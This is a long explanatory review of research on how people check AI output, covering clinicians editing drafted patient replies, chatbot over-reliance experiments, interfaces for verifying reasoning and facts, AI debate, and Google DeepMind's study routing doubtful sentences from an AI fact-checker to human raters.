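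Such a draft could still save time, because deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one. Only about 20% of the content in Gemini's drafts matched what the clinician wrote, so the clinician would have to delete roughly four sentences for every one worth keeping. The draft therefore saves time only if reading a sentence and deciding to delete it takes less than a quarter of the time needed to write one. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that physicians must be editing less than 30% of a draft before it helps substantially, and says that at 75% they might be faster starting from scratch.

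The score measures how closely a draft matches one clinician's reply, so a draft with no errors could still score low. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, the score was only 24%, about the same as for the best models. Competent clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message.

This is why Seegmiller and colleagues want to adapt models to the people who use them. Their method, TADPOLE, trains a model to prefer the better of two replies, using pairs that other programs prepare theme by theme. They applied it to three small open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The average score rose from 10% to 14% on one set of messages and from 16% to 20% on the partly invented set. The best of the three reached 25%, nearly as high as Gemini's score.

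Physicians' edits changed the content of the drafts more than these scores suggest. The table shows how often four kinds of content appeared in the replies.

| Content | Clinicians | Small models, no adaptation | Small models with TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment or testing plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

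Without adaptation, the small models gave patients an assessment and a plan when a clinician would often have asked a question first. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes in her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

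Dartmouth's article overstates the effect of adaptation by crediting it with a 26% reduction in editing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 25% without any adaptation, and adding the themes to its prompt lowered its score to 22%. The article also says that physicians who work with Burdick report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but the researchers have not yet measured this. Their hospital system did not let them use their models on live messages, so the editing savings are predictions from the score.

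### Writing first and reading the AI's version second

In all of these systems, the clinician sees the AI's text before writing anything. The Yale study of AI scribes, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar, 2026), reversed the order. AI scribes are programs that listen to a patient's visit and write the clinical note. All 104 students in a first-year medical school class examined an actor playing a patient and wrote their own notes. Afterward, 47 volunteers received the scribe's note on the same visit and revised their own as they saw fit. Older students graded the original and revised notes on ten elements, without knowing which version they were reading.

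After the revisions, nine of the ten elements showed no significant change, but the average score for the chief complaint (the line that states why the patient came) fell from 69 to 60 out of 100. Full marks for that line required the duration of the symptom, and only eight of the scribe's 47 notes included it there. Some students had apparently replaced a complete line with a shorter, incomplete one, even though 26 of the 47 students said that the scribe's note left out important details.

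The drop in that score was only borderline significant. With ten elements compared, a drop of that size would often occur by chance, although the missing durations make a real effect more plausible. Nine of the 12 students with the weakest notes improved, and eight of the 12 with the strongest got worse. This is weak evidence that the scribe helps weaker students, because extreme scores tend to move toward the average when a second version is graded.

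Talwalkar suggests that the students' notes held up because the students had formed their own judgment before they saw the AI scribe's note. The study cannot confirm this, since no group of students started from the AI's note. Having physicians write every reply before seeing the draft would also remove most of the time savings from drafted messages. It might be quicker for them to list the two or three points that a reply must contain before they open the draft. That could help with omissions such as the question about pregnancy, but it has not been tested.

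### When physicians no longer improve the answers

Early studies suggested that a specialist and a model together write better answers than either alone. Hu and colleagues describe a test in which 13 retina specialists answered questions about eye disease. Answers that specialists had edited from GPT-4 drafts were rated highest for quality, and the specialists estimated that editing had saved them time.

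OpenAI repeated the comparison with several generations of models for HealthBench (2025), a test that scores answers to health questions against some 48,000 criteria. Physicians wrote some answers unaided and tried to improve others that a model had written. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, they improved answers from September 2024 models, while their unaided answers scored lowest. They no longer raised the score when they edited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3, OpenAI's April 2025 models.

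The physicians may still have found errors in the newer answers. HealthBench measures accuracy along with completeness, communication, attention to context and following instructions, so a physician who corrects a wrong dose and also cuts three paragraphs of background may lower the score while making the answer safer. Physicians are used to writing briefly. Before the San Diego pilot, the median reply was about 210 to 280 characters long, which is too short to satisfy many criteria. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, including its own, although it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

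HealthBench scores have continued to rise, from 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3 to 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, according to OpenAI. In April 2026 the company released HealthBench Professional, a harder test of clinical work that covers consultations, documentation and medical research. A version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

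Not every model clearly beat the physicians. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists scores of 48.1 for the standard GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for Grok 4.2. OpenAI designed the test and ran its own models on it, which is a reason for caution. However, about a third of the examples came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for the models than ordinary clinical questions.

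The physicians in the 2026 comparison wrote their answers from scratch, so the results do not show whether they could have improved GPT-5.4's answers by editing them. An overall score also does not measure how many dangerous errors they would have caught. A physician who could not have written as good an answer as the model's may still notice a wrong dose in it. Measuring how often physicians catch such errors would require a larger version of Biro's test, with planted errors and current models.

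## Interfaces that help a reader check an answer

Physicians who edit a draft reply have a duty to check it, but someone who asks a chatbot a question can accept the answer without checking. Experiments at the Wharton School suggest that people often do, even when they could check the answer in their heads.

### What people do with a chatbot's answer

In experiments for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short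 explanation either way.

In the first experiment, 238 people in a university laboratory had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they gave the same answer as the chatbot 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, participants followed 73.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers.

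These figures overstate the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people were most likely to think of on their own. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, so many of those who followed bad advice would have made the same mistake alone. Participants with a chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both rates include puzzles for which they never consulted it. If an unused chatbot has no effect, consulting a wrong one lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's wrong answer and doing worse than one would have alone.

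The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who could use it were more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%). In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the others. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so either could be responsible. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, because a false answer seems correct if nobody checks it.

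Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The seven puzzles in their study cannot establish this. The puzzles also differ from factual questions, because a participant could check the answer "ten cents" by adding up the prices, but a reader cannot calculate the year a museum was founded. Tools for checking facts therefore need to do something different from tools for checking reasoning.

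### Checking a line of reasoning

In a math problem, the reader has all the necessary information and only has to follow the steps. Language models often write out their steps before the final answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) used color to make these steps easier to follow. They prompted the model to repeat the question with its key facts marked, then mark where the answer uses them. Each fact appears in the same color in both places. The method also raised the models' accuracy by two to three percentage points on most kinds of task.

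To test the highlights, the researchers had 63 students each judge ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with a limit of two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Only some of the students saw the highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
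| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster, but they caught only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% for students without highlights. Individual students varied so much that the small gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, though the drop on wrong answers is less likely to be.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would improve users' accuracy overall, because models are usually right. On the figures in the table, this is true whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But overall accuracy does not show how many wrong answers users accept. If students judged 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, at the same rates as in the test, then with highlights they would reject 147 right answers instead of 201 and finish about four hours sooner, but they would accept 23 wrong answers instead of 14.

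The likely reason is that matching colors show that an answer uses the facts in the question, but not that it uses them correctly. A solution that adds two prices when it should subtract them has as many matching colors as a correct one. The marks that helped translators fix serious errors instead pointed to words that might be wrong.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had more success with displays that break up the solution. They used school math problems and presented the solutions in four formats:

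- Plain text showed the whole solution at once.
- Stepwise text showed one step at a time beside a summary of the problem, with a color for each quantity.
- The code format turned the steps into lines of simple program code and tracked the value of each quantity.
- The graph format drew quantities and results as boxes, with lines for the operations that connect them.

Each of the 125 undergraduates used one format to judge ten solutions and name the faulty step in any that they rejected.

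| Format | Faulty steps found | Solutions judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 66.1% | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 79.3% | 80.6% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 80.1% | 82.5% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.2% | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, but differences in time between individual formats were not significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for its overall comparisons of steps found, accuracy and time, which is almost certainly a copying error. The separate comparisons with plain text still support the main result.

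Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error. A student who rejected all ten would have judged 90% correctly, more than any group did, so the share of faulty steps found is the more meaningful result. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the test provides very little information about false alarms. The frequent errors probably also kept the students more watchful than people who check a usually reliable model.

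The stepwise format also used color, but it did help students find errors. Perhaps readers redo each calculation when they see one step at a time, but skim a finished text because the colors let them. This is only a guess, since the two experiments differed in other ways, including the share of wrong answers.

None of these displays can expose a false premise that comes from outside the problem. For example, if a model starts with the wrong population for a city and correctly divides it by the city's area, the resulting density is wrong even though every step follows from the one before.

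### Explanations or search results

To check the city's population, the reader needs a source, or at least an account of what the sources contain. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these two kinds of help in an early experiment. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims, which were meant to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons.

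Five groups of 16 people took part. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim. The third saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. The fourth saw two ChatGPT texts, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.

ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table sorts the claims by whether ChatGPT was right, even for groups that never saw its verdict. The last two overall figures are estimates based on that 78%.

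| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

People who checked claims by reading ChatGPT's explanations were as accurate overall as those who read Wikipedia, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently did not notice that the wrong ones needed a closer look.

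Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. Its explanation then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. This clue is probably less useful now, because newer models seldom contradict themselves so openly.

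Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but it also made people less accurate when ChatGPT's single explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim. When asked to support the claim that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers, it repeated the error, while its argument against the claim correctly placed him fifth. Readers had no source to check the two confidently worded texts against, and they mostly chose the one that seemed more convincing.

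Si and colleagues conclude that adding explanations to the paragraphs brings no benefit, because the differences from paragraphs alone were not statistically significant. The group given both had the highest estimated overall accuracy in the table, but with 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of four points. It could also have missed a real loss when the explanation was wrong. Google DeepMind later tested a related idea by giving paid raters evidence without the program's verdict.

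### Comparing a model's answers with one another

A reader can also look for doubtful claims without an outside source by asking the model the same question repeatedly. The answers tend to stay the same when the model has learned a fact thoroughly and to vary when it is guessing. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) interviewed five users for *RELIC* and found that comparing more than about three answers by hand was too much work. Their tool compares the answers automatically.

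RELIC splits the model's main answer into claims, and a second language model classifies each of the other answers as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Blue and orange bars beside key words show the amount of support and contradiction. The reader can click a bar to see the relevant sentences, or select a phrase to see what the other answers have in its place. After editing a claim, the reader can check whether the new version has more support.

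Ten people used RELIC to correct a biography of Don Featherstone, the designer of the plastic pink flamingo. The main answer gave his birthplace as Leominster, Massachusetts, and the model's confidence in it appeared high. Only one other answer named Worcester, which is correct. One participant began to doubt the majority answer after noticing that Worcester also appeared in the name of a school, and shortened the sentence to say that Featherstone was born in Massachusetts, which removed the error.

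Another participant made a doubtful date vaguer, changing 2007 to "2000s". This is sensible if only the year is in doubt, but it does not help if the event never happened. Some participants deleted claims that the other answers neither supported nor contradicted, while others kept such claims if they seemed minor.

Participants rated RELIC 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use but rated their confidence in using it 4.6. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group and did not report how many errors remained after editing. The study is therefore evidence that people will inspect alternative answers when a tool makes this easy, but not that they catch more errors. Cheng and colleagues also warn that a model can be consistently wrong, for instance because its information is out of date.

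### Showing each claim with its evidence

Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, present a tool that searches the web instead. It checks a text claim by claim, as other automated fact-checkers do, but shows the reader the passages it found for each claim and an explanation of each verdict, along with a score for every sentence:

credibility = pieces of evidence that support the claims / all pieces of evidence

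Sentences that score below 0.3 appear in red, those from 0.3 up to 0.6 in orange, and the rest in green. Because every piece of evidence counts equally, a sentence supported by two blogs but no medical journal would be green. The reader can exclude a page or a whole category, such as blogs or social media, and the tool recalculates the score. Excluding sources is useful for medical claims, but it also lets readers remove the ones they disagree with.

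Boonsanong and colleagues tested the program but not whether it helps people. They ran it on about 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2 in which human annotators had marked the factual errors. It reached F1 scores of 84% and 87% for the two models' answers, about 44 percentage points higher on average than earlier methods. Just over half of a sample of 30 of its mistakes came from the search. For a claim about Java tea, a herbal remedy, the program retrieved a passage about ordinary black tea.

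A reader who opens the evidence could notice that it is about the wrong tea, but it is unknown whether readers would open it. The experiments with highlights and explanations suggest that some would see a green sentence and read on without opening the evidence.

### Letting readers choose their tools

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how 22 people combined such tools to check an article about the film industry. The researchers had written the article from data on 1,724 films. Participants used a browser extension that offered an automatic check of each claim, a chatbot, a searchable table of the data and a tool for drawing charts. The researchers describe the extension as a design probe, a prototype for observing what people do.

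Nine participants usually started with AI and confirmed its verdict by hand, six checked by hand first and then used AI, and four did both at once. On 55 occasions, a participant built a chart after running the automatic check. One participant stopped using the check after a single wrong verdict, which risks under-reliance, where people ignore a machine even when it is right. Another found charts too demanding and had to depend on AI tools.

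Participants took about four minutes per verdict on average, longer than the annotators who checked Japanese rumors took. They all had university degrees, and most were used to charts and AI. They also knew the researchers were watching, so ordinary readers would probably check less. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the tools made anyone more accurate.

The researchers had planted six claims in the article, each with a known verdict: three that the data supported, two that were misleading and one that the data could not settle. The table shows how often the automatic check and the participants agreed with those verdicts.

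| Type of claim | Verdicts compared | Automatic check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Overall, participants' verdicts matched the researchers' 76% of the time, and the automatic check's matched them 71% of the time. Both were nearly perfect on supported claims, but participants recognized only about half of the misleading ones. They still rated their confidence in their verdicts at an average of 6.35 out of 7.

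One claim caused most of the misjudgments. It combined a correct statistic, that dramas had the highest average rating on the film website IMDb, with the conclusion that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. A participant could have confirmed the statistic by charting the ratings, but would still have had to judge whether the conclusion followed from it.

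## Google DeepMind's test of raters working with an AI fact-checker

The 22 people who checked the film article chose their own tools, so it is hard to tell which tools improved their verdicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and four colleagues at Google DeepMind instead showed separate groups of paid raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output and compared their verdicts with those of raters who worked alone. They also tested routing, which means deciding for each sentence whether to use the human or the machine verdict.

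### The sentences, the raters and the checker

The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an illustrative example the researchers made up, someone asks why some lakes are green. The chatbot mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater has to judge the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters also saw the rest of the answer, so they could work out which elements "these" referred to.

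Three people trained in fact-checking labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote became the reference label. The researchers dropped every sentence that at least one of the three thought needed no checking.

The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Jain and colleagues selected them for general competence, not fact-checking skill, and gave them a short tutorial and a quiz. The raters could search the web and rate a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. The researchers treated the last two as inaccurate. Raters who chose "can't confidently assess" got no credit, which slightly disadvantages the human raters because the AI checker always gave a verdict.

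The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on examples written by skilled raters. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. It repeated this process 50 times per sentence, and a program discarded badly formatted attempts, leaving about 33 on average. The checker's final verdict was the most common one among the remaining attempts, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed, which could range from 50% to 100%. RELIC uses the agreement between repeated answers similarly.

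Single raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence matched it 80.6% of the time, and the AI fact-checker matched it 87.7% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, still below the checker.) Bridgers had said in a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that the crowd raters were weaker fact-checkers than the AI, and the AI weaker than experts. Her team wanted to find out whether raters and AI together could reach the experts' level.

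### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The checker was much less accurate on sentences where its attempts disagreed, while the raters' accuracy fell less. The researchers therefore used the checker's verdict when its confidence, the share of usable attempts that agreed, was above 62%, and the raters' majority vote otherwise. With 33 usable attempts, for example, the checker's verdict was used if at least 21 agreed.

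This rule assigned 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. The table shows accuracy on both parts of the set, with the number of correct verdicts in parentheses. The counts and the middle column are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Source of the verdict | 280 low-confidence sentences | 1,638 other sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 60.5% (169) | 92% (1,513) | 87.7% (1,682) |
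| Majority of unassisted raters | 71.3% (200) | 82% (1,346) | 80.6% (1,546) |
| Routing | 71.3% (200) | 92% (1,513) | 89.3% (1,713) |

Routing takes the better figure from each column. The gain over the checker alone is the share of sentences that people judge, multiplied by their lead on those sentences:

280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points

The gain was statistically significant, though chance could have moved it by about a point in either direction. It occurred only because people and the checker tended to make different mistakes. Researchers use the term complementarity when people and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. People were less accurate than the checker overall, and using their verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences would have produced about 170 fewer correct verdicts.

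The rule also limits how much people can contribute. The checker was wrong on about 125 sentences where its confidence was above 62%, and raters' verdicts did not count on any of them. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, accuracy would have been only 93.5%. Raising the threshold would let people judge more of the confident mistakes, but also many more sentences that the checker judges better than they do. Routing beat the checker only at thresholds below 74%.

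### Nine ways of showing the checker's work

Since the checker was less accurate than people on the 280 sentences, its help could easily have made their verdicts worse. To find out, Jain and colleagues ran a second wave with ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help, and eight saw different selections from the checker's output. The selections drew on five kinds of information:

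- search results, with a snippet from each page
- evidence, meaning the quotations the checker had selected, always shown together with the search results
- reasoning about each claim
- verdicts
- the confidence score

The last group saw a debate made up of two full outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and the other with the case that it was inaccurate. All nine assisted groups were warned that the material might contain errors.

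The next table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences, split by whether the checker's own verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Checker right | Checker wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
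| Debate | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row. A caption in the paper gives 69.3% as the unassisted group's overall figure, but the split figures add up to 67.3%, so the caption is probably wrong.

Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points when it was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Si and colleagues found the same pattern with ChatGPT's convincing explanations. Showing raters the confidence score as well did not prevent the loss, although the score was low for every one of these sentences. Raters who saw the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning were also misled. When raters saw only the verdict, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

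Raters also under-relied on the fact-checker. Even when shown its reasoning and verdicts, they disagreed with about one in seven of its correct verdicts.

Only the group with search results and evidence was significantly more accurate overall than the group without help. It did better when the checker was right and no worse when the checker was wrong.

The best display depends on how often the checker is right. According to the figures in the table, raters are more accurate overall with verdicts than with evidence once the checker is right more than about 74% of the time. If it were right 92% of the time, as on the confident sentences, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts would reach about 83% accuracy, and those who saw evidence about 78%. But raters would be unnecessary there, because the checker alone would be more accurate. A company that tested both displays on all its sentences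 could therefore choose verdicts, even though evidence would work better if it then sent only the doubtful sentences to people.

### Why quotations helped without misleading

To check a sentence, a rater has to find relevant pages, pick out the passages that matter and decide what they imply. The evidence display covered the first two steps and left the third to the rater. Picking out the passages seems to have been important, since raters given search results without selected quotations did not clearly benefit. Those raters also took the longest over each sentence, so extra time alone does not explain why evidence helped.

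The quotations could be useful even when the checker's conclusion was wrong, because they came word for word from web pages and a mistake in the reasoning did not make them false. An example in the paper, about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, illustrates this. The checker rates the sentence accurate with 95% confidence, on the grounds that adults need 40 mg a day and 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. But its first quotation gives the usual range as 5 to 50 mg, which the reasoning ignores. At 5 mg, 100 grams would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The sentence may still be a fair description of strawberries, but a reader would have to look at the quotation to learn that the figures vary so widely.

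*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes a theory that fits this result. It holds that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the machine's answer, and most explanations do not. The checker's reasoning mainly shows how it reached its verdict. A reader can compare a quotation directly with the sentence being checked, but still has to judge whether the source is reliable.

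*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) also found that people value evidence. The researchers showed 208 crowdworkers claims from professional fact-checking websites, with an AI's verdict and certainty score, and let them open two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had an explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

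*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance in that experiment compared with no explanation. This does not necessarily contradict the DeepMind result, because the two experiments used different comparison groups. In the crowdworker experiment, even the group without explanations saw the AI's verdict and certainty. DeepMind's comparison group saw nothing from the AI, and DeepMind found that a verdict and a confidence score were enough to mislead raters.

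How the evidence appears on the screen may also matter. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on any of the sources in a model's answer only 22–28% of the time. DeepMind's raters had the quotations directly above the sentence they were judging.

The apparent benefit of the evidence display could be due to chance. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the evidence display, which did best, had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect, a difference at least that large would still appear in about one in five such studies. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other displays. The finding that reasoning combined with verdicts misleads people is much more secure, with p-values below 0.001.

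### Debate in one round and in three

The debate display neither misled raters nor helped them. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and many raters may have stopped paying attention to it. The researchers also had not trained the checker to argue for both sides, so its argument for either verdict may have been poor.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had more success with longer debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. People chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve.

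The first figure is below 50% partly because the researchers had about half the judges start from a false belief about the topic. The second is not far above chance. Carro and colleagues also compared judges with their own first guesses, whereas DeepMind's unassisted raters could search the web. Three rounds of debate may well be better than one, but the experiment does not show that it would help someone who can look up the answer.

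### More votes and more practice

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 raters. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, coincidentally the same figure as for single raters on the whole set in the first wave. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of them, or about 237 of 280. Adding the checker's 1,513 correct verdicts on the other sentences gives about 1,750 out of 1,918, which matches the paper's reported 91.3% apart from rounding.

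The researchers compare this with the 89.3% they got by routing to unassisted raters. The 89.3% came from the first wave, while the new round was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that some of the two-point gain may be due to practice.

A third wave suggests that most of it was. Four groups drawn from the same pool of raters, now more experienced, judged the full set of sentences. Unassisted individuals reached 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the low-confidence sentences they reached 74.1%, compared with 67.3% for the unassisted group in the second wave. The third wave had about 3.6 ratings per sentence, fewer than the evidence round, but the number was the same for all four groups, so they can be compared fairly with one another.

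| Who judged the low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 after routing |
|---|---|
| One practiced rater, no help | 89.7% |
| Majority of practiced raters, no help | 90.3% |
| Majority, with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Majority, with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Majority, with all of these and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence now added 0.2 percentage points, or about four sentences, no more than expected by chance. The full output with confidence significantly lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still helped in every row, because even the misled raters were more accurate than the checker on these sentences.

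Jain and colleagues' abstract doesn't mention the third wave. It says that evidence improves raters' accuracy, which was true of the less experienced raters. Practiced raters may have become good at finding the relevant passages themselves, so the checker's quotations would have saved them little effort.

It is less clear why the raters improved. They had practiced on this task and on similar ones for other teams, but weaker raters may also have dropped out of the pool. Remembering the sentences probably doesn't explain it, since a typical rater in the first wave had seen only 42 of the 1,918. It is also unclear how much the majority vote improved. The majority vote reached 85.8% in the third wave, five points above the 80.6% in the main text but only one above the 84.7% in the appendix.

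Paying raters for accuracy made less difference than practice. In a side experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unassisted raters did somewhat better on the sentences the checker had got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts were still misled when it was wrong. Payment combined with feedback reduced over-reliance in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, so feedback may have mattered more than payment, though the tasks are very different.

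### Hours of work per corrected verdict

Raters in the first wave, who had no help, completed 25.2 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. The rate was 14.2 in the second wave, 14.8 in the repeated evidence round and 13.0 in the third wave. The second wave was slower partly because raters got only the harder sentences, but every kind of help also increased the time per sentence. The third wave was the slowest even though it included easy sentences, so the practiced raters may have been more accurate partly because they took longer.

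These rates allow a rough estimate of the time and money routing requires. Having five or six people judge all 1,918 sentences takes about 420 hours at the first wave's speed. Routing only the 280 doubtful ones to them takes about 61 hours and gives a more accurate result. The table assumes pay of $15 an hour. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports paying Prolific raters that rate in a wider follow-up, where routing added little on average. "Verdicts gained" is the number of additional correct verdicts compared with using the checker alone.

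| Who judges the 280 sentences | Hours | Verdicts gained | Cost per verdict gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or six new raters each, no help | 61 | 30 | $30 |
| Five or six raters each, with evidence | 104 | 67 | $23 |
| One practiced rater each, no help | 22 | 38 | $8 |

The first row probably understates the time raters need, because its speed comes from all sentences and hard ones take longer. The last row has the same problem, although its speed also includes groups that had help, which raises the estimate. Even so, one practiced rater per sentence corrected more verdicts than five or six new ones in about a third of the time. For a company that does this work regularly, keeping experienced raters seems more worthwhile than building a display for inexperienced ones. More votes still improve accuracy, but they take more rater time.

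### Doubts about the result

The researchers chose the 62% threshold because routing worked best at about that value on the 1,918 sentences, and then measured the gain on the same sentences. This can overstate the gain, for instance if the checker happened to do unusually badly just below 62%. Jain and colleagues call this a key limitation. The overstatement is probably small, since routing also beat the checker at a range of other thresholds, and in the third wave a threshold of 70% gave nearly the same accuracy as 62%. But that wave reused the sentences and the checker's verdicts, so only the human ratings were new.

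Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, set their thresholds on one part of their data and measured accuracy on another. On 180 factual questions that required web searches, the model GPT-5-mini scored 86.7%, people's majority vote scored 69.4% and routing scored 88.3%. Routing's gain over the model alone was 1.6 points, the same as in DeepMind's first wave, but here that is only three questions.

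Across all the tasks in that study, which included long texts and deception detection, routing gained 0.4 points. The model was about as confident in many of its wrong answers as in its right ones, so a confidence threshold could not separate them. Xu and colleagues also found that people and the model often failed on the same questions. DeepMind's checker had unusually informative confidence scores, so a company copying the method would first have to test its own checker's scores.

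Another weak point is that the reference labels came from people. If the trained fact-checkers and the crowd raters made the same mistake, the crowd's verdict counted as correct and the AI checker's correct verdict counted as wrong. Such mistakes are most likely on difficult sentences, which are also the ones routed to people. The raters led the AI checker by about 30 verdicts on the 280 sentences. Correcting one such label would lower the raters' score by one and raise the checker's by one, so 15 wrong labels, about 5% of the 280, would erase the lead. Erasing the lead of the majority vote with evidence would take about 34.

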